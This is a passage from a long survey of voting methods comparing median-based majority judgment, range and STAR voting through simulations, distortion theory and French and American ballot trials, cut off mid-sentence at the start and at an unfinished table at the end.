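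Y wins on medians, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer X. Laslier gives a similar example and notes that the result can't be defended as protecting a passionate minority, because the one voter who prefers Y does so only slightly. He explains that a candidate's median is the lowest grade among the half of the voters who like that candidate best. Majority judgment elects the candidate for whom this grade is highest and ignores the other half of the voters.

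Brams, in *Comparison of Three Voting Systems*, notes that range voting can also elect a candidate whom only one voter prefers. If one voter gives A 6 and B 1, and four others give A 1 and B 2, A wins by 10 to 9. But on a scale from 0 to 9, one voter can outweigh at most eight others who each prefer the other candidate by a point. With medians there is no limit, since the two groups of 50 could each contain a million voters and Y would still win. Majority judgment therefore fails Pivato's overwhelming majority condition.

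The example depends on a close balance between the two large groups. One more voter who gives X a 1 and Y a 0, or two more who give X a 5 and Y a 4, would make X win. Laslier takes a more political case from Warren Smith, based on the 2000 American presidential election.

| Voters (per cent) | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| **Median** | **4** | **6** | **0** |

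Nader wins, although 97 per cent of voters prefer Gore to him. Laslier calls Nader a spoiler, but that isn't quite accurate, because Nader himself wins and Gore stays ahead of Bush whether or not Nader runs. The result would still surprise Gore's supporters, who elected Nader by giving him a 6.

Balinski and Laraki reply that majority rule has a worse fault. Suppose three voters score A 2, 1 and 0, and score B 1, 0 and 3. A wins by two votes to one, but B's scores from best to worst are 3, 1 and 0, while A's are 2, 1 and 0. If only the scores matter and not who gave them, B should win. This reply depends on that premise, which a majoritarian can reject. It also doesn't support Y in the election with 101 voters, because Y's sorted scores are better than X's only in the middle position.

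They also prove that, among methods meeting their conditions, only majority judgment agrees with majority rule in large, polarised electorates. In a polarised electorate, a voter who grades one candidate higher than another voter does never also grades the opponent higher. In their example, three voters grade A "Excellent" and B "Poor", and four grade A "Fair" and B "Good". B wins on medians and by majority rule, four votes to three. Range voting with 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for "Excellent", "Good", "Fair" and "Poor" would elect A by 23 to 15. So majority judgment gives less weight to an intense minority here than range voting does. In *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, Balinski accused Laslier of misdescribing the method and its supposed paradoxes.

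### When voting hurts your favourite

Unlike range voting, majority judgment lacks the participation property, so adding a ballot that favours the winner can make that candidate lose. Laslier illustrates this with an example adapted from an earlier paper, in which nine friends use majority judgment to choose between two restaurants, and then two more arrive.

| Number of grades | Excellent | Very good | Good | Quite good | Acceptable | Mediocre | To be rejected | Median |
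|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nine friends | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Quite good |
| B, nine friends | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Acceptable |
| A, eleven friends | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Quite good |
| B, eleven friends | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Good |

The latecomers grade A "Excellent" and B "Very good". They prefer A, which was already winning, but their votes make B win. Two high grades move the median of each list up by one place. A's median stays at "Quite good" because the next grade up is the same, while B's rises from "Acceptable" to "Good".

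Even indifferent voters can decide the result. If the latecomers grade both restaurants "Excellent", B wins, and if they grade both "Acceptable", A wins. This violates separability, one of the conditions Macé used to single out range voting.

Balinski and Laraki answer that every method that always elects a Condorcet winner can also punish people for voting. Among methods based on grades, only those that add points avoid the problem, and Balinski and Laraki reject those because of renumbering and exaggeration. They consider the paradox less likely than an exact tie under majority rule and insignificant in practice. Range voting isn't a Condorcet method, so that comparison doesn't count against it. The claim that the paradox is rare is more relevant to a national election than to a committee of eleven.

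### Rules between the median and the mean

Later writers tried to keep some of the median's resistance to exaggeration while reducing its sudden jumps. Jennings looked at the tie-break. Suppose 41 of 100 voters grade a candidate above the majority grade and 40 below it. The shortcut ranks this candidate ahead of a rival with 30 above and 20 below. If one voter switches from above to below, the candidate falls behind that rival and also behind another with 20 above and 30 below. Jennings proposed breaking ties by

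(α − β) / (2(1 − α − β)),

where α and β are the shares above and below the majority grade. The candidate's value then moves only from 0.026 to −0.026, between the rivals' 0.10 and −0.10. Jennings concedes that the original tie-break is harder to manipulate.

He also proposed a different rule, the linear median. On a scale from 0 to 1, a candidate's result is the largest number y such that at least a share y of the voters gave a score of y or more. If 70 per cent give 1 and 30 per cent give 0, the result is 0.7, the same as the average, while the median is 1. A voter who wants the candidate to get a particular result still does best by giving that score. Balinski and Laraki had shown that only fixed-position rules have this property, but they required the result to rise whenever every voter raises their score, and Jennings dropped that requirement. X still loses the election with 101 voters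 under the linear median, by 0.495 to 0.505 when the scores are divided by 5.

In *Deepest Voting*, Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues (2021) place the mean and the median in one family of rules. For each candidate, one version of their method finds the number x that minimises the sum of |s − x|ᵖ over all the scores s. With p = 1 this is the median, with p = 2 the mean, and values in between give intermediate rules. With p = 1.5, X beats Y by about 2.97 to 2.03. But every p above 1 uses the distances between scores, so renumbering the grades can change the winner again. Aubin and colleagues also show that, under rules in the family, voters can still get a worse result by taking part, and a Condorcet winner can lose.

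## How much the extra information is worth, 2000 to 2026

The debate over medians relied mostly on single elections that each side constructed to make the other's rule look bad. To measure how much scores add to rankings, researchers can also assign every voter a utility for every candidate, run the election, and calculate how far the winner's total utility falls short of the best candidate's. Some average this shortfall over many simulated elections, while others look for the election in which a rule does worst.

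### Bayesian regret

Smith took the average in his 2000 paper. His program repeats the same steps for each election:

1. It gives each voter a utility for each candidate.
2. The voters fill in their ballots, either honestly or strategically in response to a poll.
3. The voting rule picks a winner.
4. The program adds up all the voters' utilities for the winner, and does the same for the utilitarian winner.
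5. It subtracts one total from the other. The difference is the regret of that election.

A rule's Bayesian regret is its average regret over many elections. A rule that always elected the utilitarian winner would have zero regret.

The program generates utilities at random. In the simplest method, every utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In another, each voter and each candidate has a position from −1 to 1 on up to four issues. To get a voter's utility for a candidate, the program multiplies their positions on each issue, then adds up the products and some random noise, so being on the same side of an issue raises the utility. A third method draws utilities from a bell curve, the distribution that the issue model approaches as the number of issues grows.

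Smith combined these generators with two to five candidates and five to 200 voters, and ran at least 666,666 elections in each of the 144 resulting settings. In every setting, range voting had the lowest regret or tied for it, both among rules with honest voters and among rules with strategic voters. In later writing, he also counts variations such as voter ignorance, for a total of 720 settings, and reports the same result against about 30 methods. The 30 methods in the 2000 paper include many rules twice, once with honest and once with strategic voters, as well as deliberately bad methods, such as picking a candidate at random.

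The table shows the regrets for 20 voters and five candidates, with utilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing the winner at random gives a regret of 1.50.

| Rule | Honest voters | Strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Borda | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Approval voting | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| A Condorcet method | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Hare | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Plurality | 0.49 | 0.92 |

Honest range voting has some regret because the simulated voters rescale their utilities to use the ballot's full range of scores, as in relative utilitarianism. With two candidates, this turns every rule in the table into majority rule, with a regret of 0.14. With five candidates, most voters have a candidate near each end of the utility scale, so rescaling distorts their opinions less.

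With honest voters, by these figures, plurality removes 68 per cent of a random winner's regret, Borda 91 per cent and range voting 97 per cent. Most of the gain over plurality therefore comes from letting voters rank the candidates, and strength of preference adds another six points. With strategic voters, range voting's lead is wider, at 79 per cent against 53 for Borda and 39 for plurality.

In some comparisons, how voters behave matters more than which ballot they use. Honest voters using Borda or the Condorcet method do better than strategic voters using range voting. Smith mentions that his conclusion might therefore not hold if people wrongly believed that honesty was the best strategy under a Condorcet method but knew how to exaggerate under range voting. The Condorcet method could then do better.

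### What the simulations assume

Smith rejects an older measure, the share of elections in which a rule picks the Condorcet winner, as contrived to make Condorcet's method look best. A majoritarian can make a similar objection to regret, which gives range voting an advantage because it judges every rule by total utility and an honest range ballot is a rescaled list of utilities. The simulation also assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same for every voter, an assumption Arrow rejected.

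The strategic results have a more specific weakness, which is that the simulated polls always name candidates 1 and 2 as the frontrunners, whatever the voters want. Smith justifies this by noting that his generators treat all candidates alike, so a poll could put them in any order, but the simplification is harmless only if polls reveal nothing about who is popular. Under plurality, his strategic voters all choose between the two frontrunners, so the winner is the majority's choice from a random pair. As expected, plurality has the same regret in his tables, 0.92, as a separate rule that holds a majority vote between two random candidates. He also proves that the Hare rule and several Condorcet methods elect the same candidate when voters put one frontrunner first and the other last.

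Real frontrunners usually have some support, so the simulation probably overstates how badly strategic voters do under plurality and ranking rules. Lehtinen's models also suggest this, since strategic voting usually raises total utility in them. The claim that plurality causes 2.3 to 3.0 times as much regret as range voting when voters are strategic is therefore less secure than the comparison for honest voters.

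Voters may also be unsure of their own utilities. After the political scientist Steven Brams raised this concern, Smith added random errors to what voters believed about the candidates while still measuring regret by their true utilities. The table compares the results for 200 voters and four candidates when the errors are large, with a standard deviation of 0.99 on utilities that run from 0 to 1.

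| | Range voting | Plurality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, well informed | 0.22 | 1.26 | 5.8 |
| Honest, with errors | 3.12 | 3.39 | 1.1 |
| Strategic, well informed | 0.85 | 2.32 | 2.7 |
| Strategic, with errors | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.1 |

Range voting still comes first, but its advantage nearly disappears, because a more detailed ballot is of little use to voters who don't know which details to report.

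The random generators also make candidates unrealistically alike. With 20 voters and utilities between 0 and 1, a random winner's total utility averages 10, and the best of five candidates averages about 11.5. As the electorate grows, random differences between voters cancel out and the average loss per voter shrinks. Under honest plurality with four candidates, it falls from 0.019 with 20 voters to 0.006 with 200. In a real electorate, where opinions cluster, the differences between candidates could be much larger or follow another pattern.

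### STAR voting

Shentrup's counting method, a majority runoff between the two highest scorers, is now called STAR voting, short for "score then automatic runoff". In 2023 its supporters published simulations that measure voter satisfaction efficiency, the share of the regret from picking a winner at random that a voting rule removes.

STAR's runoff gives voters a reason to show their order of preference, though not to show how strong it is. For the voter with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C, the best range ballot is 9, 9, 0 when all ties are equally likely. Under STAR, that ballot gives the voter no say if A and B become finalists. A ballot of 9, 8, 0 gives B one point less in the first count but gives A a full vote in that runoff.

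The runoff also limits the damage from exaggeration. In the earlier election where 60 honest voters score A 10 and B 6 and 40 exaggerating voters score A 0 and B 10, range voting elects B. With two candidates, STAR is the same as majority rule, so A wins by 60 to 40. If the 40 were reporting their true utilities, however, electing A instead of B would lower total utility by 160 points.

### When the best rule changes with the problem

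*Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (Nunley, June 2026) simulates a long series of votes on laws instead of a single election, and includes STAR among the voting methods. The laws are 25 switches, each on or off, and each of 100 citizens also has 25 fixed traits. The amount each switch or trait contributes to a citizen's welfare depends on K other switches and traits, with K between 1 and 20. The larger K is, the more the effect of changing one law can depend on the other laws. In each round the program picks two laws at random and the citizens vote on the four possible settings.

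The best rule varied with complexity. Adding up raw utilities, which Nunley calls cardinal score voting, was best when K was 3 or less. At low to moderate complexity, the best rule gave options 1, 0.87, 0.68 and 0 points in order of rank. Borda was best at moderate complexity, with K between about 8 and 14. STAR was best at the highest complexity when laws interacted both with each other and with citizens' traits.

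Nunley suggests that each later rule in this sequence extracts richer information from the voters. That is hard to accept, because Borda uses only the order of the utilities that score voting adds up. Score voting may instead lose because of how the rounds are set up. Each round offers four options, including leaving the laws alone, and score voting picks the one with the highest total. No rule can do better in a single round, so score voting can lose only over the long run. Because it never accepts a step that lowers total welfare, it can get stuck where every available change makes things worse but a series of changes would help. A rule that sometimes picks a worse option can escape that position. If this explanation is right, the study is more about searching for good laws than about the value of information in one election.

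The study also assumes that everybody votes sincerely. When citizens elected representatives instead of voting on laws, score voting ranked first or nearly first in most cases. Plurality ranked first when voters chose candidates who resembled them and those candidates mostly served their constituents. When candidates always pursued their own interests, no rule consistently ranked first.

### The worst case

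Averages depend on how researchers generate utilities. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure that avoids this choice, called distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, define it as

distortion = the largest possible value of (total utility of the best candidate) / (total utility of the winner),

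where the search covers every election the rule could face. Most of this work assumes that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always elects the utilitarian winner, and 3 means that it can elect someone with a third of the best total.

Suppose that 51 voters slightly prefer x to y and 49 strongly prefer y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 51 voters, each | 0.51 | 0.49 |
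| 49 voters, each | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **26.01** | **73.99** |

Majority rule elects x, although the ratio of y's total utility to x's is 73.99 / 26.01, or about 2.8. The rankings would be the same if the 51 cared a lot and the 49 hardly at all, so no rule that uses only rankings can distinguish the two elections. If a majority share s of the voters elects x, the ratio is at most (2 − s)/s, because the majority might be almost indifferent while everyone else values only y. The worst case is 3 for a bare majority, 2.3 for 60 per cent and 1.7 for 75 per cent. Range voting has a distortion of 1 if voters report these utilities exactly.

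The figure of 2.8 depends on each voter's utilities adding up to 1. If they run from 0 to 1 instead, each of the 51 voters values x at 1 and y at 0, and majority rule elects the utilitarian winner. Regret needs only comparable units, but distortion is a ratio and also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the table leaves y ahead by the same 47.98, so the regret doesn't change, but the ratio drops to 1.4.

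### Rankings of many candidates

The worst case deteriorates quickly as the number of candidates, m, grows. Suppose 100 voters choose among ten candidates. Twelve voters put A first but value all ten equally, at 0.1 each. The other 88 voters split among eight favourites, 11 for each. They all rank B second, and value their favourite and B at 0.5 each and everyone else at 0. Plurality elects A, whose total value is 1.2, although B's total is 45.2, about 38 times as much.

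A cleverer use of the rankings doesn't solve the problem. Electing B, whom 88 voters rank second, isn't safe, because the same rankings could come from voters who value only their favourites, and then B's total would be zero. Borda did very well in Smith's averages but has unlimited distortion for the same reason. If half the voters rank A, B, C, D and half rank D, B, C, A, Borda elects B even if nobody gets any utility from B.

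With m candidates, plurality's distortion is at most m². The winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them must value the winner at 1/m or more. With n voters, the winner's total is therefore at least n/m², and no candidate's total can exceed n. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance can improve on m² by more than a constant factor.

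Lotteries do better because they can give every plausible winner some chance, but they have limits too. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 100 voters, and the voters form ten groups of ten, each group with a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites no more than a one-in-ten chance. If that group values only its favourite and the other 90 voters are indifferent between all 100 candidates, the favourite's total is 10.9 and the lottery's average is at most 1.9. The ratio is 5.7, which is of the order of √m (here 10). In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) found a lottery whose distortion never exceeds that order, which is therefore the best that rankings alone can guarantee.

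Results of this kind leave out constant factors, which matter when there are few candidates. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for up to five candidates under rules that award points from the rankings and elect each candidate with a probability proportional to their points. The exact figures were much better than the general bounds, and different rules performed best. The paper also shows that there is always a worst case in which each voter values some number of top choices equally and the rest at zero. Its method finds the safest lottery for any set of rankings. In the election split 51 to 49, that lottery elects x about 50.7 per cent of the time. This cuts the worst ratio from 2.9 to 1.5, but few electorates would accept a near coin toss after a majority vote.

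### A few questions about strength

A little information about how strongly voters prefer candidates can do what a complete ranking cannot. Suppose that, in the ten-candidate election, officials ask each voter how much their favourite is worth to them and elect the candidate with the highest total. Then they ask about each voter's top two.

| What the count uses | Winner | Best total divided by winner's |
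|---|---|---|
| First choices | A | 38 |
| Value of each voter's favourite | One of the eight other favourites | 6.7 |
| Values of each voter's top two | B | 1 |

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) proved in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* that, with m candidates, asking voters how much they value each of their top λ candidates limits the distortion to 1 + (m − 1)/λ. One question per voter therefore reduces the order of the distortion from m² to m.

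A better method chooses which candidates to ask about. Suppose a voter has ranked 16 candidates and values the favourite at 0.4. Officials want to find the last candidate on the ranking worth at least half as much, 0.2. They ask about a candidate near the middle, then about one further up or down depending on the answer. Finding the place takes about four questions. They then treat everyone ranked above that place as worth 0.2. Repeating the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on gives a rough picture of all the voter's utilities. Amanatidis and colleagues show that asking each voter on the order of (log m)² questions keeps the distortion below a constant for any number of candidates m. With log m questions, the distortion is on the order of √m, as good as the best lottery based on rankings. These guarantees don't require utilities to add up to 1, and they still hold, with a worse constant,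 if each answer is wrong by up to a constant factor.

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, proved that guaranteeing constant distortion takes at least about log m questions per voter, so the exact number lies between log m and its square. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) gives a rule that asks each voter only two questions and has distortion of order √m for some elections, including those with at least as many candidates as voters.

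Caragiannis and Fehrs also applied distortion to averages. In their model, voters draw each utility independently from the same distribution. If utilities are 0 or 1 and almost all are 0, most voters rank the candidates nearly at random, which obscures the preferences of the few who care. Every rule based on rankings can then have an average distortion on the order of m, about as bad as ignoring the ballots. Asking each voter a single well-chosen question reduces the distortion to a constant. If utilities are spread evenly over a range, even a random winner has at least half the best average total utility. The value of asking about strength of preference therefore depends heavily on how rare strong preferences are.

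### Bits and distortion

A strict ranking of ten candidates takes 21.8 bits. A ballot on which voters name their top two and mark each with one of four values, say 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, has 1,440 possible forms, so it takes only 10.5 bits. In the election with ten candidates, officials can tell from the shorter ballot that B is best, but they can't tell this from the rankings.

Mandal and colleagues worked out this trade-off in general. To keep the distortion at or below d, each voter must send about m/d bits if the questions are fixed, and about m/d³ if officials can vary them at random, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the distortion therefore takes twice as many bits on a fixed ballot and eight times as many on a randomised one. A ballot about as long as a full ranking can keep the distortion constant if it asks about utilities, while a ranking counted without a lottery leaves it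 at m².

Approval ballots can also carry strength of preference if officials tell voters where to draw the line. According to *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024), one well-chosen threshold is enough for a distortion of the order of √m. Random thresholds can do better. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Bhaskar and others, whose rule approaches a distortion of 1 as the number of voters grows. The reason is that if each voter gets a random number between 0 and 1 and approves every candidate worth more than that, someone who values x at 0.51 will approve x 51 per cent of the time. In the election split 51 to 49, the average number of approvals is 26.01 for x and 73.99 for y, exactly the utility totals. Approval ballots can therefore reproduce the range result in a large electorate, even though no single ballot shows how strongly anyone feels.

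Collecting scores helps less if they are discarded after each district picks its winner. *The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) studies elections in which the candidate who wins the most districts takes office. With m candidates and k districts of equal size, the distortion of range voting rises from 1 to 1 + mk/2. Suppose five candidates each win one of five districts of 100 voters, and x wins the tie-break. In x's district, every voter values each candidate at 0.2. Voters in another district value only y, and voters in the other three split their utility evenly between y and the local winner. The total utility is 20 for x and 270 for y, a ratio of 13.5. Plurality is worse, with a limit of about 95 for the same number of candidates and districts, but most of the loss under range voting comes from districts reporting only their winners.

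### When preferences follow distance

Rankings are far more reliable if voters prefer candidates who are closer to them, for example on a map of political opinions. Researchers then add up the voters' distances to the winner and compare the totals. The distances have to be consistent with each other, so a voter who is close to two candidates must be nearly indifferent between them. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, among rules that use only rankings and no chance, the best has a distortion of exactly 3, however many candidates there are. A rule that also uses how many times further each voter is from one candidate than from another can lower the distortion to at most 2. This is a much smaller improvement than the one from m² to 1 without the assumption about distance.

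The length of the ballot still matters for rules that don't use chance. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that if each voter sends b bits about their ranking of m candidates in a single round, such a rule has a distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. For 100 candidates and 10 bits, that is 18.6. But electing the favourite of one randomly drawn voter has an average distortion below 3 and needs only first choices. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) includes a proof that a rule without chance needs at least half a bit per voter on average to keep the distortion at 3, however many rounds it has, because if too many voters stay silent, all of them could prefer the losing candidate.

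### How much information is enough

The theorems show that a voting rule can choose well without the maximum information. A few honest answers about strength of preference can be worth more than a complete ranking, and the approximate values that Amanatidis and colleagues allow are much coarser than a full scale. But this reduces the number of questions mostly when there are many options. With m = 1,000 options, (log₂ m)² is about 100 questions, compared with 1,000 for scoring every option. With 16 it is 16, one per candidate, and with five it is slightly more than five, so an ordinary election might as well ask voters to score everyone.

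A fine scale can help even if only a few voters use it honestly. In an example Smith takes from the mathematician Donald Saari, 999 voters prefer A to B and like both far more than C, while one voter ranks them C, B, A. If everybody approves their top two, B wins by 1,000 to 999. If 20 of the 999 give B a score of 0.9 instead of 1, A wins by 999 to 998. Smith guesses that about 10 per cent of voters would be honest.

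Kempe doubts that people can always supply the numbers. He thinks it reasonable to expect software agents to calculate utilities when they vote on economic options, but much less realistic to expect people to measure their distance from politicians. Coarse questions, such as whether one candidate is worth at least twice as much as another, are easier for voters to answer than questions asking for exact scores. Amanatidis and colleagues show that, when utilities add up to 1, about as many coarse questions as exact ones are enough for a constant distortion.

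The guarantees also assume that voters tell the truth. In the election split 51 to 49, each of the 51 gains by claiming to value x at 1 and y at 0. If they all do so, x wins the total of the reported values by 51 to 49, as it would under majority rule, and the ratio is again about 2.8.

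## Trials with voters and public use, 2002 to 2026

Theory predicts that strategic voters in a large election will give only top and bottom scores. To find out what people do, French researchers have set up mock polling stations beside real ones at presidential elections since 2002. People who have just cast their official vote can fill in a second ballot under a different voting rule. They vote in a booth, as in the real election, but the second ballot doesn't affect the official result.

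### The French trials

The first trial took place in Orsay, near Paris, and the village of Gy-les-Nonains. Voters marked which of the 16 candidates they approved. According to Balinski and Laraki, 2,587 people took part and cast 813 different ballots. If everyone had judged the candidates only by their position on a line from left to right, there could have been at most 137 different honest ballots. So these voters did not meet the condition under which Duncan Black proved that majority rule never cycles.

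Balinski and Laraki's 2007 trial of majority judgment, also in Orsay, produced 1,733 valid ballots, 1,705 of them different. François Bayrou, a centrist who came third in the official vote, finished first. About 23 per cent of voters gave the same grade to two of the main contenders, Bayrou and the socialist Ségolène Royal, and half of these voters gave both their highest grade. A strict ranking would have forced everyone who graded the two equally to invent a preference.

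In 2012, Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues ran the largest test of numerical scores, reported in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (2014). They invited all 4,319 people who voted at five polling stations, and 2,340 agreed to take part. Each participant cast an approval ballot and a score ballot. The scale was −1, 0, 1 in Louvigny, a small town in Normandy; 0, 1, 2 in Saint-Étienne; and 0 to 20, the scale of French school marks, in Strasbourg.

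François Hollande, who won the real election, came first under every rule. The table shows how the six leading candidates ranked among all ten.

| | Official first round | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande (socialist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy (conservative) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Le Pen (far right) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mélenchon (left) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
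| Bayrou (centre) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joly (green) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Marine Le Pen and Nicolas Sarkozy lost ground because few people outside their own camps liked them. Among people who voted for someone else in the official election, 12 per cent approved of Le Pen and 19 per cent of Sarkozy, compared with 33 per cent for Bayrou and 31 per cent for Jean-Luc Mélenchon. Plurality ballots do not record these opinions.

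These rankings depend on a large correction. Participants were volunteers, and conservatives were less willing to take part. About 41 per cent of those who revealed their official vote had chosen Hollande, compared with 33 per cent of all voters at the same stations and 29 per cent nationally. The researchers therefore kept only the 1,294 ballots with a usable answer about the official vote and weighted them to match the national result. In Strasbourg, a Le Pen voter's ballot counted 4.67 times and a Joly voter's 0.29 times, a ratio of 16 to 1. If the few Le Pen voters who took part were not typical of her supporters, the weighting magnified the error.

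The trial also took the candidates and their campaigns as given, but under a score ballot Le Pen might have tried harder to appeal to people who would never put her first, and other parties might have run different candidates.

### Few voters use only the extremes

Under approval voting in 2012, a quarter of participants approved just one candidate. The equivalent on a score ballot is to give the top score to one candidate and the bottom score to everyone else, which only 2.2 per cent did in Louvigny, 6.5 per cent in Saint-Étienne and 3.9 per cent in Strasbourg.

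These figures leave out people who gave top scores to several candidates and bottom scores to the rest, which is also a strategic ballot. Scores from Strasbourg, reported in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017), show that at most 29 per cent of voters there can have done this. A strategic voter would give at least one candidate a 20, but after weighting only 2.94 per cent of all scores were 20s, which is 0.29 per ballot with ten candidates. More than half of all scores lay strictly between 0 and 20.

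This is strong evidence that people given a score ballot will try to describe their opinions when nothing is at stake. It is much weaker evidence about a binding election, because some of the same people voted tactically when their votes counted. In Strasbourg, 8.8 per cent had voted in the official election for a candidate they scored lower than another. Half of them had voted for Hollande, presumably because he could win. Another 13.1 per cent had voted for one of several candidates who shared their top score, and some of these votes may also have been tactical.

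Voters do not always choose middle scores carefully. Two thirds of the Strasbourg scores were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and Baujard and colleagues suggest that a scale with nine levels would suit most voters better than one with 21. They also compared each voter's approval and score ballots. In Strasbourg 8.9 per cent of voters contradicted themselves by scoring a candidate they had not approved above one they had, compared with 3.4 per cent in Louvigny and 3.8 per cent in Saint-Étienne.

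The longer scale still let people express distinctions that the shorter ones hid. On the three-level scales, almost a third of consistent voters gave the same score to a candidate they approved and one they didn't. With 21 levels, only 9 per cent did. Entropy measures the extra detail in bits and takes account of how rarely voters use some of the levels. By this measure, a score in Strasbourg carried about 3.3 bits out of a possible 4.4, and a score in Saint-Étienne about 1.4 out of a possible 1.6. The gain is real, but some of it is noise.

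The overall pattern of scores differed little. When Baujard and colleagues merged the 21 levels into three equal groups, the bottom, middle and top groups held 60, 23 and 17 per cent of the scores, compared with 61, 22 and 17 per cent in Saint-Étienne. But differences in a few candidates' scores changed the order of some of the places below first.

### What a minus sign changes

In 2012, voters used a scale of −1, 0, 1 differently from a scale of 0, 1, 2, though the two are the same in theory because adding a point to every score doesn't change the winner. Scores in Louvigny, which used the first scale, averaged 0.82 after a point was added to make them comparable, against 0.56 in Saint-Étienne, which used the second.

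Little-known candidates did better on the scale with a negative score partly because officials counted a blank as 0, which is the middle score on that scale and the worst on the other. Many people leave these candidates blank. Jacques Cheminade, who had won 0.25 per cent of the official vote, rose from 0.12 to 0.51.

Blanks cannot explain all of the difference, because the share of top scores also rose for several candidates. Eva Joly, the Green candidate, received the top score from 8 per cent of voters in Saint-Étienne and 20 per cent in Louvigny. People seem to have treated a positive number as a sign of support. On the scale of 0, 1, 2, a majority gave the middle score to at least one candidate they approved. On the scale of −1, 0, 1, where the middle score is 0, 73 per cent of voters gave the top score to every candidate they approved.

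Baujard and colleagues asked whether a larger top score on the −1, 0 scale would restore the order found with 0, 1, 2. The top score would have to be at least 7.5 for Le Pen to overtake all the minor candidates, and at that value Bayrou would have dropped from second place to fourth. Changing what the scores are worth in the count therefore cannot undo the effect of the label.

The 2017 trial removed the problem with blanks by counting them as the lowest score and telling voters so. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports on 1,677 voters, 661 in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, Normandy, and 1,016 in Strasbourg. The organisers assigned the scales at random within each place, so differences between towns could not affect the comparison. They compared scales of 0 to 3 and 0 to 5 in Hérouville, and three-level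 and four-level scales with and without a −1 in Strasbourg. The table shows average scores for some of the eleven candidates in Strasbourg, with a point added on the scales that start at −1.

| | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon (left) | **1.22** | 1.21 | **1.57** | **1.79** |
| Hamon (socialist) | 1.09 | **1.28** | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Macron (centre) | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
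| Le Pen (far right) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Asselineau (minor) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Cheminade (minor) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Minor candidates again gained most from the negative score. All six did significantly better with it on the three-level scale, and five did on the four-level scale. Le Pen's scores did not change significantly, so Cheminade, who trailed her on both scales that start at 0, overtook her on both that start at −1. Voters who knew nothing about a candidate were apparently willing to give a 0 when that was the lowest score, but reluctant to give a −1. Those who disliked Le Pen gave her the lowest score whether it was 0 or −1.

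Mélenchon led on three of the four scales, but Benoît Hamon led on the scale from −1 to 1. These are unweighted scores from volunteers in one city, so they are weak evidence of who would have won in France, where Emmanuel Macron led the official first round. They do show that changing the labels on the scores can change which candidate comes first in a close contest. This is a problem for Hillinger, who preferred a ballot with the scores −1, 0 and 1. It is also a problem for the claim that a score means nothing beyond its effect on the result, since the voters who avoided −1 were responding to something other than that effect.

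Baujard and colleagues also concluded from the trial that longer scales tend to help little-known candidates relative to polarising ones and give more weight to voters who use only the extremes. They therefore treat greater expressiveness as a benefit with drawbacks, and not as a reason to make the scale as long as possible.

### The 2016 American survey

The main evidence for the United States comes from an online survey in the last days before the 2016 presidential election. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, designed the survey, and the polling firm GfK ran it. Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, analysed answers from 2,347 people, a sample they found representative of American adults. Respondents voted by plurality, by approval, on a scale of 0 to 5, and by ranking their top three candidates for a count under the Hare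 rule. A separate question asked for their honest assessment of the candidates on the same 0 to 5 scale.

The survey split respondents at random into two groups. One group saw the four main nominees, and the other saw those four plus five more, including Bernie Sanders, who had lost the Democratic nomination. With four candidates, Hillary Clinton beat Donald Trump under plurality, approval and range voting. With nine, she won under plurality and the Hare rule, but Sanders won under range voting, by 2.72 to 2.32. The approval result was too close to call, with Clinton at 39.8 per cent and Sanders at 39.3.

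Sanders also came first when Igersheim and colleagues applied majority and utilitarian criteria to the honest assessments. Range voting and the utilitarian test were almost bound to agree, because people gave much the same scores in answer to both questions. His wins in one-to-one majority contests are more informative, since range voting does not always elect a Condorcet winner. But he had not been through an autumn campaign as a nominee, and his scores might not have lasted through one.

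The random split also tests whether voters change their scores when the list of candidates changes, a question Arrow's example leaves open.

| | Approval, 4 candidates | Approval, 9 candidates | Average score, 4 candidates | Average score, 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
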